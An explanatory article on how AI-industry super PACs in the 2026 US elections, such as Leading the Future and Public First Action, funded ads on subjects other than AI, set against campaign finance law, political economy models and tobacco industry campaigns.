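# Proxy-issue campaigning by technology money and its effect on AI regulation

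## What proxy-issue campaigning is and the rules that allow it

Proxy-issue campaigning is spending to elect or defeat a candidate because of one policy while advertising about other subjects. Tobacco, energy and cryptocurrency companies have all done it in the United States. In 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) companies, executives and investors did it in races for Congress. Before the March primary in Texas's 10th congressional district, for example, American Mission bought an ad promoting Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer from Austin, as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior" (after Donald Trump's slogan, Make America Great Again). American Mission is an arm of Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The Texas Tribune reported that the ad did not explicitly mention AI. The closest it came was a line about Gober's support for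 technology investment in Texas to "defeat China".

American Mission spent about $372,000 airing that ad and about $747,000 on Gober altogether. According to AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, the group accounted for nearly half of all ad spending on his behalf. He won the nomination in a field of ten, with 51 percent of the vote according to The American Prospect. It is hard to say how much the ad helped, because Trump had endorsed Gober and Club for Growth PAC, the political committee of a free-market group, reported that its sister committees had put in more than $200,000.

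### The sponsor's issue and the advertised issue

In a proxy-issue campaign, the sponsor's issue differs from the advertised issue. The sponsor's issue is the policy that motivates the group to spend. Leading the Future is open about its own, describing its work on its website as "identifying, maintaining, and growing pro-AI candidates" (quoted in Claypool, 2026, *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*). The advertised issue is the subject of the ad, which in Gober's case was loyalty to Trump. Nobody can observe a motive directly, so any claim about the sponsor's issue rests on what the group states, who funds it and which candidates it picks.

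The line isn't perfectly sharp. Gober's ad mentioned technology investment, and American Mission promised in another ad that Jessica Steinmann, who won the Republican nomination in the 8th district, would "promote and advance American innovation". A useful test is whether a viewer could tell from the ad how the candidate would vote on the sponsor's issue. Both ads fail this test, since a person can want both American innovation and strict rules for AI developers.

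The same test applies to groups that want stricter rules. Public First Action, a nonprofit backed by the AI company Anthropic, favours stronger safeguards. The Tribune found that its allied committees, Defending Our Values PAC and Jobs and Democracy PAC, also ran ads that did not mention AI.

People confuse proxy-issue campaigning with several other practices that call for different remedies. A sponsor's simplest alternative is to advertise on its own issue. If American Mission had told Texans that Gober would stop states from regulating AI, voters could have counted that for or against him. They might still have disliked the amount of money involved, which is a separate complaint.

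The practice also doesn't require lying about a candidate. The ad's description of Gober as a "Trump conservative" was largely accurate, because he had Trump's endorsement and had been chief lawyer for the super PAC that Elon Musk set up to support Trump in 2024. But the ad didn't disclose why its sponsors ran it.

Proxy-issue campaigning doesn't require hiding the donor. Federal records show who funds Leading the Future. Its largest corporate donor, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had given $50 million by the end of March 2026, according to Claypool. A group could also keep every donor secret while advertising only about AI. Some groups can do both, and a name like Jobs and Democracy PAC helps obscure both the donors and their interest in AI.

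### Primaries, safe seats and outside money

Each member of the US House of Representatives represents one district, and almost every winner is a Democrat or a Republican. The parties choose their nominees in primary elections. In Texas, a candidate needs more than half the vote to win a primary outright; otherwise, the top two meet in a runoff. In a safe seat, one party is almost sure to win the general election in November, so that party's primary decides who holds the seat. Gober's district "leans heavily Republican", according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk PAC’s Lawyer Files for Congressional Seat in Texas* (2025). In a more solidly Republican seat around Lubbock, American Mission spent about $579,000 on ads and text messages for the businessman Tom Sell in the opening weeks of a runoff.

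A voter in such a primary casts one vote for a candidate who has positions on many policies, and so cannot choose on border security, taxes and AI separately. This is called issue bundling. The choice is decided by issues with high salience, which is the weight voters give an issue when they choose a candidate, as distinct from their opinion on it. Polls that the Tribune cites show that most voters are sceptical of AI and oppose data centres in their communities, but a Texan can hold both opinions and still pick a nominee for his loyalty to Trump.

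The law limits how much each donor may give to a candidate's campaign, but outside groups follow different rules. USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition* describes an independent expenditure as money spent on messages for or against a candidate without coordination with that candidate's campaign. A super PAC (political action committee) may raise and spend unlimited sums in this way, but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

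Many sponsors also run a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, named after the section of the tax code that covers "social welfare" organisations. Such a group may campaign as long as that isn't its primary activity, and the public generally cannot learn who its donors are (Chung, 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). Leading the Future and Public First Action each belong to a network made up of a lead committee, affiliated super PACs (usually one for each party) and a nonprofit.

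### How unlimited spending became lawful

The Supreme Court drew the basic distinction between gifts to candidates and spending in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congress may limit gifts, because a donor can trade a large gift for a favour. The Court thought spending carried less risk of such a trade, and did not let Congress cap it overall. A stricter rule still barred corporations and unions from using their own funds to urge votes for or against a federal candidate.

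The Supreme Court struck down that ban on January 21, 2010, in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film critical of Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on cable during the 2008 presidential primaries. The Court held that independent expenditures, even by corporations, "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption". The ban on corporate gifts to candidates remained in place.

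The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces these laws, also describes in its summary of the case an argument the Court rejected. In *Austin*, a 1990 case, the justices had worried about corporate wealth with "little or no correlation to the public's support for the corporation's political ideas". That concern closely fits proxy-issue campaigning, where a sponsor whose own idea may be unpopular buys ads about a popular one. Since 2010, the government has not been allowed to limit the spending for that reason.

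A corporation or a billionaire could now spend without limit, but a group that pooled money from many donors could still take only $5,000 a year from each. SpeechNow.org, a small association that wanted to pool money without that limit, had asked the FEC for guidance in November 2007. The commission then had two members and needed four to act, so it gave no answer and the group sued. On March 26, 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled for SpeechNow. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, gifts to a group that only spends independently cannot corrupt either. SpeechNow meant to accept money only from individuals, but in July 2010 the FEC relied on both rulings to let such committees take corporate and union money too.

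A lower court anticipated one of the consequences in 2008, when it denied SpeechNow a preliminary injunction. According to the FEC, the court warned that wealthy donors could hide behind "dubious and misleading names".

Claypool, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, counts $12.8 million in disclosed corporate money in federal elections in 2010, $461 million in 2024 and $517 million for 2026, with data only through March. Public Citizen campaigns to overturn *Citizens United*, but the count comes from federal filings. It is more likely to be too low than too high, because it leaves out what corporations give through nonprofits.

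Campaign finance law is still changing, mostly toward looser limits. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to strike down limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates (South China Morning Post, *‘Big win!’ US Supreme Court again rejects cap on political campaign spending*, 2026). Maine voters went against this trend in 2024 by capping gifts to super PACs at $5,000, but a federal judge blocked the cap the next year. An appeals court in Boston heard the case in July 2026 (Miller, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*, 2026). The case could be important because the Supreme Court has never ruled on the part of *SpeechNow* that lifted limits on such gifts.

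### What sponsors must disclose

The judges upheld disclosure requirements in both 2010 rulings. The *SpeechNow* court held that voters have a legitimate interest in learning which groups are behind messages about a candidate and whose money pays for them. Federal rules accordingly require disclosure of who is spending, how much, and which candidate the spending supports or opposes, but not the reason for it.

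Under the rules in the FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers*, an outside group's ad must give the group's full name and a street address, telephone number or website, and state that no candidate authorised the message. On radio and television, a representative must also say aloud that the group "is responsible for the content of this advertising". On television, the written notice must stay up for at least four seconds and fill at least four percent of the picture's height. The law therefore required the Gober ad to name American Mission, but not to name Leading the Future or any donor, or to mention AI. State rules on such notices don't apply to ads that concern only federal candidates.

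A super PAC must also report its spending to the FEC, which publishes the reports. According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, the group must report within 48 hours once its spending on a race reaches $10,000. In the last 20 days before the election, it must report within 24 hours once its spending reaches $1,000. These filings allowed Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* to list the exact sum spent to support Gober, $747,550.

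Donors' names become public more slowly. Title 52, *Voting and Elections*, of the United States Code requires committees to file quarterly or monthly reports that itemise everyone who gave more than $200. Donations made in the final weeks of a race can therefore stay undisclosed until after the vote, as can every donor to a committee formed in those weeks. If the donor is a nonprofit, the report may show only the nonprofit's name. A nonprofit that buys candidate ads itself must report the spending within 48 hours once it reaches $10,000, according to the FEC's *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*.

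Broadcasters keep another record, which does cover issues. Since 2002, stations have had to keep a public file on requests to buy time for messages on matters of national importance, including candidates and federal elections, according to *Revisions to Political Programming and Record-Keeping Rules* (2022) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting. The file must name the buyer and its chief executives or board members. It must also identify the office, the election or the issue "to which the communication refers", according to the law firm Wiley's newsletter *FCC Clarifies Political File Rules and Warns of Further Enforcement Action*. That means the advertised issue, so a station could complete the form for the Gober ad correctly without mentioning AI.

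No federal rule requires an advertisement to mention the sponsor's issue. A voter who wanted to know that issue would have had to look up American Mission, find its parent and read the parent's website. The Tribune did roughly this for its readers, but published its account after the primary.

Enforcement was also weak in 2026. The FEC again had only two members and went 19 months without the four it needs to approve penalties, as Greenwood (2026) reported in December in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*. It kept publishing reports while more than 300 enforcement matters piled up. Weak enforcement matters for illegal coordination and for late or false filings, but it makes little difference to proxy-issue campaigning as such, which breaks no rule that a full commission could enforce.

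### What is at stake in AI regulation

By March 2026 members of Congress had introduced hundreds of AI bills in the current session and passed almost none of substance, while states wrote their own laws, some of them on the safety of the most capable systems. The two networks disagree largely about which level of government should decide. Leading the Future wants a single national framework, and Public First Action wants states to keep their authority. A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. The rule that frees federal campaign ads from state notice requirements is a small example. Preemption can replace fifty sets of rules with one strict standard, a weak one, or almost no rules. In March the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Because one act of Congress could override laws passed by many states,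 both sides have good reason to care about the outcome of individual congressional primaries, such as one in Texas.

### From money to accountability

Several steps connect a donor's cheque to an AI law, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. The money has to pay for a message, and the message has to change votes. Then either the winner has to act differently from the candidate who would otherwise have won, or other legislators have to change what they do because they noticed the spending. Finally, those actions have to change the law.

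Experts whom the Tribune interviewed disagree about how the money affects policy. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks sponsors mostly elect "kindred spirits" who already agree with them. Gober is an example, since he had founded a lobbying and advisory firm for start-ups in AI and related fields. On this view, the effect depends largely on whether ads win races, and Roberts adds that new members may have little influence anyway. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, expects a wider effect because politicians who received nothing may still fear angering an industry that can spend so much. If he is right, a network could shift policy even if it lost many of its races.

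It is unclear whether voters and fellow legislators can hold a member to a position on AI that never came up in the campaign. A Republican who voted for Gober because of the ad wanted an ally of Trump in Congress, and would have no obvious reason to complain however Gober voted on preemption.

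## Why a group advertises a subject other than its own

Economists and political scientists studied low-salience policies in other regulated industries long before AI companies entered politics. Their models explain why an industry benefits when few people base their vote on its issue, and how campaign money adds to that benefit. The models don't explain why a group would advertise a different subject, which takes a separate calculation. People disagree about whether doing so amounts to concealment.

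### One vote for many policies

*Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003) compares US states where voters elect utility regulators with states where politicians appoint them. When a politician appoints the regulator, regulation is bundled with the politician's other issues. Regulation isn't salient for most voters, so few will switch sides over it. People with a stake in the industry might, which gives politicians an electoral incentive to please them. When voters elect the regulator directly, regulation is the only salient issue in the race, and the parties do best by running pro-consumer candidates. Besley and Coate also compared outcomes across states and found more pro-consumer policies where voters elect regulators.

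Suppose 700 of 1,000 voters want strict rules for an industry and 300 want light ones. In a ballot measure on the rules alone, the industry would lose 700 to 300. But a candidate election bundles the rules with other issues. If only 5 percent of each group choose a candidate based on the rules, one who sides with the industry loses at most 35 votes and may gain 15. That would leave him with a net loss of 20 votes, which he can make up elsewhere.

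A member of Congress is much more like the politician who appoints a regulator than like an elected regulator, and in 2026 voters favoured stricter AI rules but gave other issues higher priority. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), a national poll from September, found that 71 percent preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. But Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities. The Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) also found the economy in first place. An AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

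In Besley and Coate's case, industry stakeholders are numerous or motivated enough for candidates to court their votes. AI differs because few congressional districts have many voters who work for or invest heavily in AI companies, and the people who do vote on AI may mostly want stricter rules. Low salience therefore lets a candidate side with AI companies without losing many votes, but it doesn't make doing so a way to win them.

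### What campaign money adds

A group that spends money on campaigns can gain by advertising a subject other than its own. In *Legislators and Interest Groups*, Denzau and Munger (1986) treated policy as something that legislators supply at a price. Interest groups offer campaign contributions and voters offer votes, both of which help legislators win re-election. A legislator's price depends partly on how productive his effort is, which varies with his committee seats, priorities and ability. It also depends on what the unorganised voters in his district want. If they care about the policy, he loses votes by giving the group what it wants, so he needs more money to compensate. Groups will therefore generally look for legislators whose voters are indifferent.

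Denzau and Munger reached the fairly hopeful conclusion that voters with preferences get some representation without organising, because they make their legislator more expensive for interest groups to influence. But this protects voters only if they vote on those preferences. If people in a district dislike AI but vote on the economy, their legislator is about as cheap to influence as one whose voters are indifferent to AI.

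*Electoral Competition with Informed and Uninformed Voters* (Baron, 1994) models elections more explicitly. Two candidates raise money by choosing policies that benefit interest groups, then spend it to influence voters who don't know about those policies. Informed voters know the policies and vote accordingly, so each candidate has to trade informed votes against the uninformed votes that money can attract.

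Baron's result depends on the kind of policy. A particularistic policy, such as a special tax provision for one firm, benefits only contributors, and its cost is spread too thinly to provoke organised opposition. If enough voters are uninformed, the two candidates take different positions on such a policy, and the gap widens as the share of uninformed voters grows. A collective policy affects a whole class of people, whether or not they contributed. On collective policies, both candidates adopt the position of the median informed voter and receive no contributions.

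Preemption of state AI laws looks like a collective policy, since it would help even AI developers that gave nothing to any super PAC. Yet CNBC (2026) found that the two biggest AI political committees had spent at least $44 million on 40 House and Senate candidates by the end of June 2026, and the groups said they had raised more than $200 million. Actual giving probably differs from Baron's model because the groups in the model give to help the candidate they prefer, and have no reason to give once both candidates hold the same position. Real candidates differ, and another Republican in Gober's Texas primary might have voted differently on preemption.

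### The price of a concession

*Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics* (Grossman and Helpman 1994; journal version 1996) also models groups that pay to change what candidates promise. It distinguishes an electoral motive for giving, which is to help a preferred candidate win, from an influence motive, which is to change the candidates' positions.

In their model, two parties compete for seats in a parliament, which they win in proportion to their votes. Each party has a fixed position on ideological issues such as abortion. The parties have no preferences on other issues and promise whatever wins the most seats. Interest groups first tell each party how much they would give for each possible platform. The parties then choose their platforms, the groups pay, and the campaign and election follow, with everyone assumed to keep their promises.

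A share α of voters is uninformed. These voters can't evaluate the parties' non-ideological policies, and some of them will move toward whichever party spends more. The remaining share, 1 − α, compares the platforms. In the simplest version, party 1's share of the seats is:

s = ½ + b + (1 − α)f(W₁ − W₂) + αh(C₁ − C₂)

Here b is party 1's initial advantage in popularity. W₁ and W₂ are the average welfare of informed voters under each party's policies, and C₁ and C₂ are the parties' campaign spending. The number f measures how readily informed voters switch parties over policy, and h measures how readily uninformed voters respond to spending.

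Without contributions, a party would choose the policy that is best for the average informed voter, giving welfare W*. Suppose a single group wants a policy that would give these voters only W. The party will agree if the group's money wins back at least as many votes as the policy loses, so the lowest price is:

C = [(1 − α)f ÷ αh] × (W* − W)

The ratio (1 − α)/α is 1 when half of voters are uninformed and 1/19 when 95 percent are, so the same concession costs a nineteenth as much in the second case. This formalizes the point about AI, as long as people who know a candidate's AI position but ignore it when voting count as uninformed.

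The lone group therefore gets platforms that compromise between its own welfare and that of the average informed voter. The party with better prospects moves further toward the group and receives more money, because its promises are more likely to become law. The group pays more than the minimum price only if it has a strong reason to care who wins. For that, the two platforms must differ a lot in value to the group, campaign spending must move many votes, and extra seats must matter for passing the policy.

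It's unclear how well this applies to a primary in a safe seat. Candidates from one party tend to have similar ideologies, so an informed voter gives up less by switching between them, which raises f in the model and makes a concession more expensive. But uninformed voters probably also switch more easily between two Republicans than between a Republican and a Democrat, which raises h and makes a concession cheaper. The formula doesn't show which effect is larger.

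The law also prevents a super PAC from giving a candidate money in return for a promise. But the groups Grossman and Helpman describe don't need an explicit deal, only for politicians to understand that support depends on their positions, just as gun control advocates know not to expect money from the National Rifle Association. AI groups can convey this in public. In February, Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reported that Public First Action had called on candidates to make clear where they stand on AI. Many candidates with support from AI super PACs signal their backing for the technology on their campaign websites, according to The Texas Tribune. A group's staff will read those pages even though most voters will see only the ads.

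These models assume that donors want something in return for their money. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, argued that contributions are a form of political participation and not a way to buy policy. If companies could buy policies worth billions, they would be expected to spend far more than they did. This is a serious objection to applying the models to ordinary campaign gifts. It seems weaker for a few large donors who fund a committee devoted to one industry's rules, which *Citizens United* made much easier eight years later. In NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who sponsored a state AI safety law and became Leading the Future's first target, described the group's $100 million plan as essentially a venture capital investment with possible returns in the trillions.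 As a candidate under attack, he had a strong incentive to describe it that way.

### Choosing the subject of the ad

In Grossman and Helpman's model, uninformed voters respond to how much each party spends, and it makes no difference what the ads are about. A super PAC has to choose a subject. A simple way to compare subjects is:

votes gained = voters × share who vote on the issue × share of those whom the ad moves

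In a hypothetical group of 1,000 voters, 60 percent vote on immigration and 5 percent vote on AI. An immigration ad that wins over 3 percent of the immigration voters gains 1,000 × 0.60 × 0.03 = 18 votes. An ad that openly promotes an unpopular AI position and drives away 10 percent of the AI voters loses 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5 votes. The sponsor does 23 votes better with the immigration ad. These numbers and the variations in the table are invented, and real advertising effects differ from race to race.

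| Subject of the ad | Share who vote on the issue | Share of those moved | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 60% | 3% toward the candidate | +18 |
| AI, unpopular position | 5% | 10% away | −5 |
| AI, popular position | 5% | 10% toward | +5 |
| AI, popular position, higher salience | 25% | 10% toward | +25 |

A sponsor whose AI position is popular should also choose immigration if only 5 percent of people vote on AI, because its AI ad would win 13 fewer votes than its immigration ad. With the same 10 percent response, the two ads win equal numbers of votes when 18 percent of people vote on AI. Above that level, the sponsor with the popular position should switch to AI, while the sponsor with the unpopular one has even more reason to avoid it.

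The calculation leaves out that an ad about AI might lead more people to base their vote on AI. This would make naming the issue even worse for a sponsor with an unpopular position and somewhat better for its rival. The calculation also assumes that both ads reach the same people at the same cost. A group could instead send an AI message only to voters who would welcome it, which might be worthwhile even if few people base their vote on AI.

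### The case that this is ordinary persuasion

Defenders of the practice can point out that every campaign talks about what voters care about. A candidate whose main interest is water policy will advertise on jobs, and a union that wants new labour laws may run ads about health care. On this view, a sponsor leaves out its own issue because mentioning it would make the ad less effective, and would leave it out even if voters agreed with the sponsor's position.

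United Democracy Project (UDP), the super PAC of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), is an example from outside business. AIPAC's cause is American support for Israel, but UDP's ads seldom mention Israel. *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* (Mueller, 2025) reports that in 2024 UDP spent $9.87 million against Jamaal Bowman of New York and $5.24 million against Cori Bush of Missouri, both Democratic members of the House. AIPAC is open about its cause, so hiding it is probably not the only reason the ads avoid the subject. It could still be one reason, because Israel divided Democratic voters that year and an ad about it might have driven some of them away.

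The crypto industry's network, Fairshake, joined both races a month or two after UDP, spending $2.08 million against Bowman and $1.41 million against Bush. Fairshake says it chooses races solely by whether a candidate will help pass crypto legislation. If so, two sponsors with unrelated issues wanted the same two people out of Congress. Because a candidate bundles positions on many issues, one defeat could serve both sponsors, and neither had to persuade voters of its own case.

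The behaviour of Public First's committees is better evidence for the defence that voters' low interest in an issue can lead a group to advertise other subjects, even when its position isn't unpopular. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who founded Public First, told NOTUS that his side had "$50 million and 85% of the public sentiment" against $100 million and 15 percent for its rival. Even if 85 percent is too high, a group with majority support has little reason to hide its position. Yet *'I got crushed'* (Wieder, 2026), published in the Los Angeles Times in June, reported that both AI networks had largely avoided ads that mention AI. One ad for Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah, quoted Trump's promise that she "will never let you down". An Anthropic-backed super PAC had spent more than $950,000 supporting her.

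This doesn't fully clear Public First. Public First Action told Axios that it wants AI policy to be a standard campaign topic and not an afterthought, but an ad about Trump's opinion of Maloy does nothing to bring that about. The network also has a reason to avoid mentioning AI apart from its position on the issue. Voters who want strict AI rules may still distrust an ad funded by an AI company, and an ad that mentioned AI might lead them to ask who paid for it.

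The defence also doesn't show that the practice is harmless. Coate (2003), in *Power-hungry Candidates, Policy Favors, and Pareto Improving Campaign Finance Policy*, assumed that ads give truthful information about candidates and that voters respond rationally. He argued that limits on contributions, together with matching public funds, could still be Pareto improving, meaning that they could make some people better off and nobody worse off, because candidates in his model can promise policy favours to raise money. His limits apply to gifts to candidates, so the result doesn't transfer directly to super PACs, but it shows that honest ads on popular subjects can have a downside for voters.

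### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

The most direct evidence of why a sponsor advertised another subject would be its own message tests. If they showed that an AI ad won votes, but fewer than an immigration ad, ordinary persuasion would be enough to explain the choice. If they showed that the AI ad lost votes, the sponsor had a reason to conceal its issue. Emails or memos about why it chose a subject or a committee's name would also help, but outsiders rarely see these or the test results.

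They can compare ads across races, though. A group that only wants to persuade should mention AI where many people vote on it, whatever the group's position. If it wants to conceal an unpopular position, it should be more careful about mentioning AI in those places. Bores's primary in Manhattan offers a little evidence. Leading the Future released an ad in late 2025 that attacked his support for AI regulation, according to NOTUS, and Wieder describes an ad from the other network that promoted his AI law as a reason to elect him. So both networks sometimes mention AI. But Bores was already known for that law, so staying silent about AI would have hidden less there than in Texas.

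An experiment could test whether the omission matters to voters. Researchers would show everyone the same ad and tell a randomly chosen half who paid for it and what the sponsor wants from Congress. If that half supported the candidate less than the other half did, the missing information was affecting votes. That conclusion would hold whether or not the sponsor meant to hide anything, which may be why the experiment is more useful for policy than an argument about motives.

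Public evidence from 2026 suggests that both networks advertised other subjects probably mainly because AI was a low priority for voters. Leading the Future also had a second reason, since polls suggest that open support for lighter AI rules would have lost its candidates votes.

### Rival money, the press and rising salience

The simplest models have one group paying for one policy, but AI regulation has two well-funded sides. Grossman and Helpman also analyse several groups, and find that each party behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the welfare of all group members and all informed voters, with the same weight for members of every group. If every voter belonged to exactly one group, and informed voters were typical of the electorate, the parties would choose the same policies as if everyone were informed. This does not by itself show that Public First's money corrects for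 Leading the Future's, because the result depends on both conditions.

That would be too optimistic, because most people who have an opinion about AI belong to neither network, and a few donors decide what each network asks for. The two networks also mostly stay out of each other's races, so voters in a given district usually see only one side's ads. Even when they compete, the rival may not tell voters about the first group's unpopular AI position. In the example above, doing so gains the rival 5 votes, while its own immigration ad gains 18. When AI has low salience, both sides have a reason to talk about immigration.

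Journalists could expose the AI money instead. In Baron's model and in Grossman and Helpman's, the uninformed share of voters is fixed, so news coverage can't reduce it. But according to Wikisum's *Denzau and Munger*, a set of old graduate-student notes, Denzau and Munger held that challengers and the media have an incentive to find out and publicise what a legislator has done, even if voters don't follow policy. This works less well for a candidate with no voting record, or in a safe seat, where a challenger who discovers the AI money after the primary has little chance of using the discovery to win in November.

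The models also treat salience as fixed, but in 2026 campaigns fought over it. Democratic consultants in three top-tier House races privately told candidates to avoid talking about AI regulation, for fear that tech groups would spend heavily against them. Goddard (2026), in *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate*, relayed this from Politico in September. If candidates follow such advice, voters hear less about AI and have less reason to vote on it. The threat of spending then helps preserve the low salience that makes the spending effective, even if the groups buy no ads.

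Other Democrats moved in the opposite direction, advertising AI in order to elect Democrats. In late October, Tomorrow Together planned a $4 million campaign against four House Republicans in swing districts in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, according to *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026). The ads attacked them for a 2025 vote for a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In polls the group commissioned, majorities in all four districts said that candidates' AI positions mattered to their vote. That is a much weaker claim than that AI would decide their vote, and the group had a reason to talk the issue up. Still, it was willing to spend about $1 million per district on it.

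## How tobacco and energy companies campaigned on other subjects

Outsiders rarely learn why a sponsor ran ads about a subject other than its own. The tobacco industry is an exception, because legal settlements with 46 state attorneys general opened more than 40 million pages of company documents to the public. *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (Apollonio and Bero, 2007) reconstructs one campaign from about 200 of those documents.

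In 1978 the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' trade association, gave a presentation on its fight against a California ballot measure to restrict indoor smoking. According to the presentation, quoted in SourceWatch's wiki page *Tobacco industry public relations strategies*, the industry's research had confirmed that it could not win an argument about health, so it had to "shift the battleground from health to a field more distant and less volatile". The industry chose government intrusion as its subject instead. This is direct evidence that a sponsor avoided a subject because it expected to lose on it, and not only because voters cared more about something else.

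A proxy-issue campaign in the strict sense tries to elect or defeat candidates by campaigning on another subject, as in Chris Gober's Texas primary. The tobacco industry's 1978 campaign in California did not fit this definition. It reframed a policy by changing the reasons people considered when judging it. A Californian who voted no because he disliked government intrusion still knew he was voting on smoking, and his vote counted only toward that rule. Most of the best-known tobacco cases are also reframing, while the energy companies got involved in elections for office.

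### A weak smoking law presented as a strict one

By 1994 California had some of the toughest smoking rules in the country. According to *Tobacco War*, a history of the state's tobacco politics, activists had won hundreds of local ordinances. The legislature had also just banned smoking in most indoor workplaces. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, wanted a single, looser state standard that would preempt the local rules, so it and other tobacco companies put Proposition 188 on the November ballot.

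The measure would also have been hard to undo. Only a two-thirds vote of the legislature could have changed it, according to *Prop. 188*, a Los Angeles Times commentary opposing it. *The Policy Dystopia Model*, a 2016 review of the industry's political tactics, lists "foreclosing the legislative space", or making future regulation harder to start and pass, among the industry's aims, alongside defeating, delaying and weakening a policy.

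The tobacco companies' public message was nearly the opposite of their aim. Their committee called itself Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions, and its billboards promised tough rules. Macdonald, Aguinaga and Glantz (1997), in *The defeat of Philip Morris' 'California uniform tobacco control Act'*, describe how the companies presented the measure as a way to keep cigarettes from children and protect people from secondhand smoke. The campaign was openly about smoking rules, the issue the companies cared about, but it misled voters about whether the measure would strengthen or weaken those rules. The Proposition 188 campaign was therefore a different and worse deception than the Gober ad.

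Tobacco companies spent about $18 million, far more than the health groups opposing them, and lost by about 71 percent to 29. Macdonald and her colleagues write that the companies "nearly succeeded", which fits the earlier campaign better than the final margin, since the measure had been ahead before many voters knew who was behind it. Health groups publicised the tobacco money, and a foundation paid for separate, nonpartisan ads identifying each side's funders.

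Proposition 188 did not become law, and the workplace smoking ban took effect. The ban was extended to bars in 1998. According to CancerNetwork, Stanton Glantz, the study's senior author, thought Proposition 188 would have prevented that extension. The sponsor's name was probably so damaging because voters were deciding a single issue. Those who learned that Philip Morris had written the measure could infer what it would do and vote no without giving up anything else they wanted.

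### A movement with no visible sponsor

In 1994 RJ Reynolds, the maker of Camel, wanted to stop two federal regulatory plans. In February the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it intended to regulate tobacco as a drug. In April the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed an indoor air rule that would have restricted smoking at work.

RJ Reynolds first responded openly, with a newspaper ad in June that showed a man in front of a pickup truck, one of "America's 45 million smokers", who wanted the government off his back. In October a public relations firm, Mongoven, Biscoe and Duchin, proposed a coalition based on the slogan, called Get Government Off Our Back. The coalition's resolution asked elected officials to shrink government and cut needless regulation at every level. Its literature described it as a grassroots movement that grew out of public anger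 at waste, and its organisers claimed to be protecting small businesses. Apollonio and Bero found no public statement or press report from the period that identified RJ Reynolds as the founder.

Over time, the membership lists hid the tobacco industry's involvement better. The first press release, in North Carolina, named tobacco growers and distributors among the members. By 1995, none of the 39 organisations on a national list had an obvious link to tobacco, though at least 18 had received money from the industry and three more had split off from groups that had.

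The coalition held rallies in 12 states in March 1995. RJ Reynolds recruited a Florida state senator, Mario Diaz-Balart, to speak at one of them with "no mention of tobacco", according to a company document. The company also wrote opinion articles that people from the allied groups signed as their own. When it could, it sent those allies instead of its own lobbyists to oppose cigarette taxes and indoor smoking laws.

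Apollonio and Bero do not give a total cost, but the tobacco industry gave one member, Citizens for a Sound Economy, an estimated $400,000 in 1994. That group also fought the FDA separately.

It is also harder to say who won. In February 1995 the House of Representatives passed a freeze on new federal regulations that matched the coalition's resolution almost word for word. Apollonio and Bero found no evidence of whether the match was deliberate, and the freeze never became law. The FDA issued its tobacco rule anyway in 1996, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2000, ruling that Congress had not given the agency power to regulate tobacco. OSHA withdrew its proposal in December 2001, almost six years after mentions of the coalition tapered off in RJ Reynolds's files.

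Apollonio and Bero seem to overstate their case when they call the coalition an "unqualified success" that helped derail both regulations. They acknowledge that they relied on documents and press reports and did not interview policymakers, so the coalition's influence remains uncertain. Their evidence much better supports the narrower claim that hiding the sponsor got RJ Reynolds a hearing from people who might have refused to meet a tobacco lobbyist.

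This campaigning could work without anyone winning an election, but according to the documents, one industry ally did run for the Nevada legislature, campaigning on his work with the coalition. People could have voted for him as an opponent of big government without knowing that a cigarette company had organised the cause.

### A tobacco tax and the Oregon constitution

From 1988 onward, health advocates took tobacco taxes directly to voters in many states to get around the industry's influence in legislatures. The industry responded by sorting voters into groups and modelling which taxes it could defeat. It needed to give people who disliked smoking a reason to vote no, but it did not need to persuade people that smoking was harmless.

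In November 2007, Oregon voted on Measure 50, which would have raised the cigarette tax by 84.5 cents a pack to pay for children's health insurance. Its supporters in the legislature lacked the three-fifths majority needed to pass an ordinary tax bill, so they proposed a constitutional amendment, which they could send to voters with a simple majority. Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds, who wanted to keep the tax down, could then argue that a tobacco tax had no place in the state constitution. They also called the measure a blank cheque for the government.

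The companies spent about $12 million, roughly three times what supporters spent and a record for an Oregon ballot measure at the time. Voters rejected the measure by about 59 percent to 41, leaving the tax unchanged. In 2009 the legislature found other money for children's insurance, mainly from taxes on insurers and hospitals.

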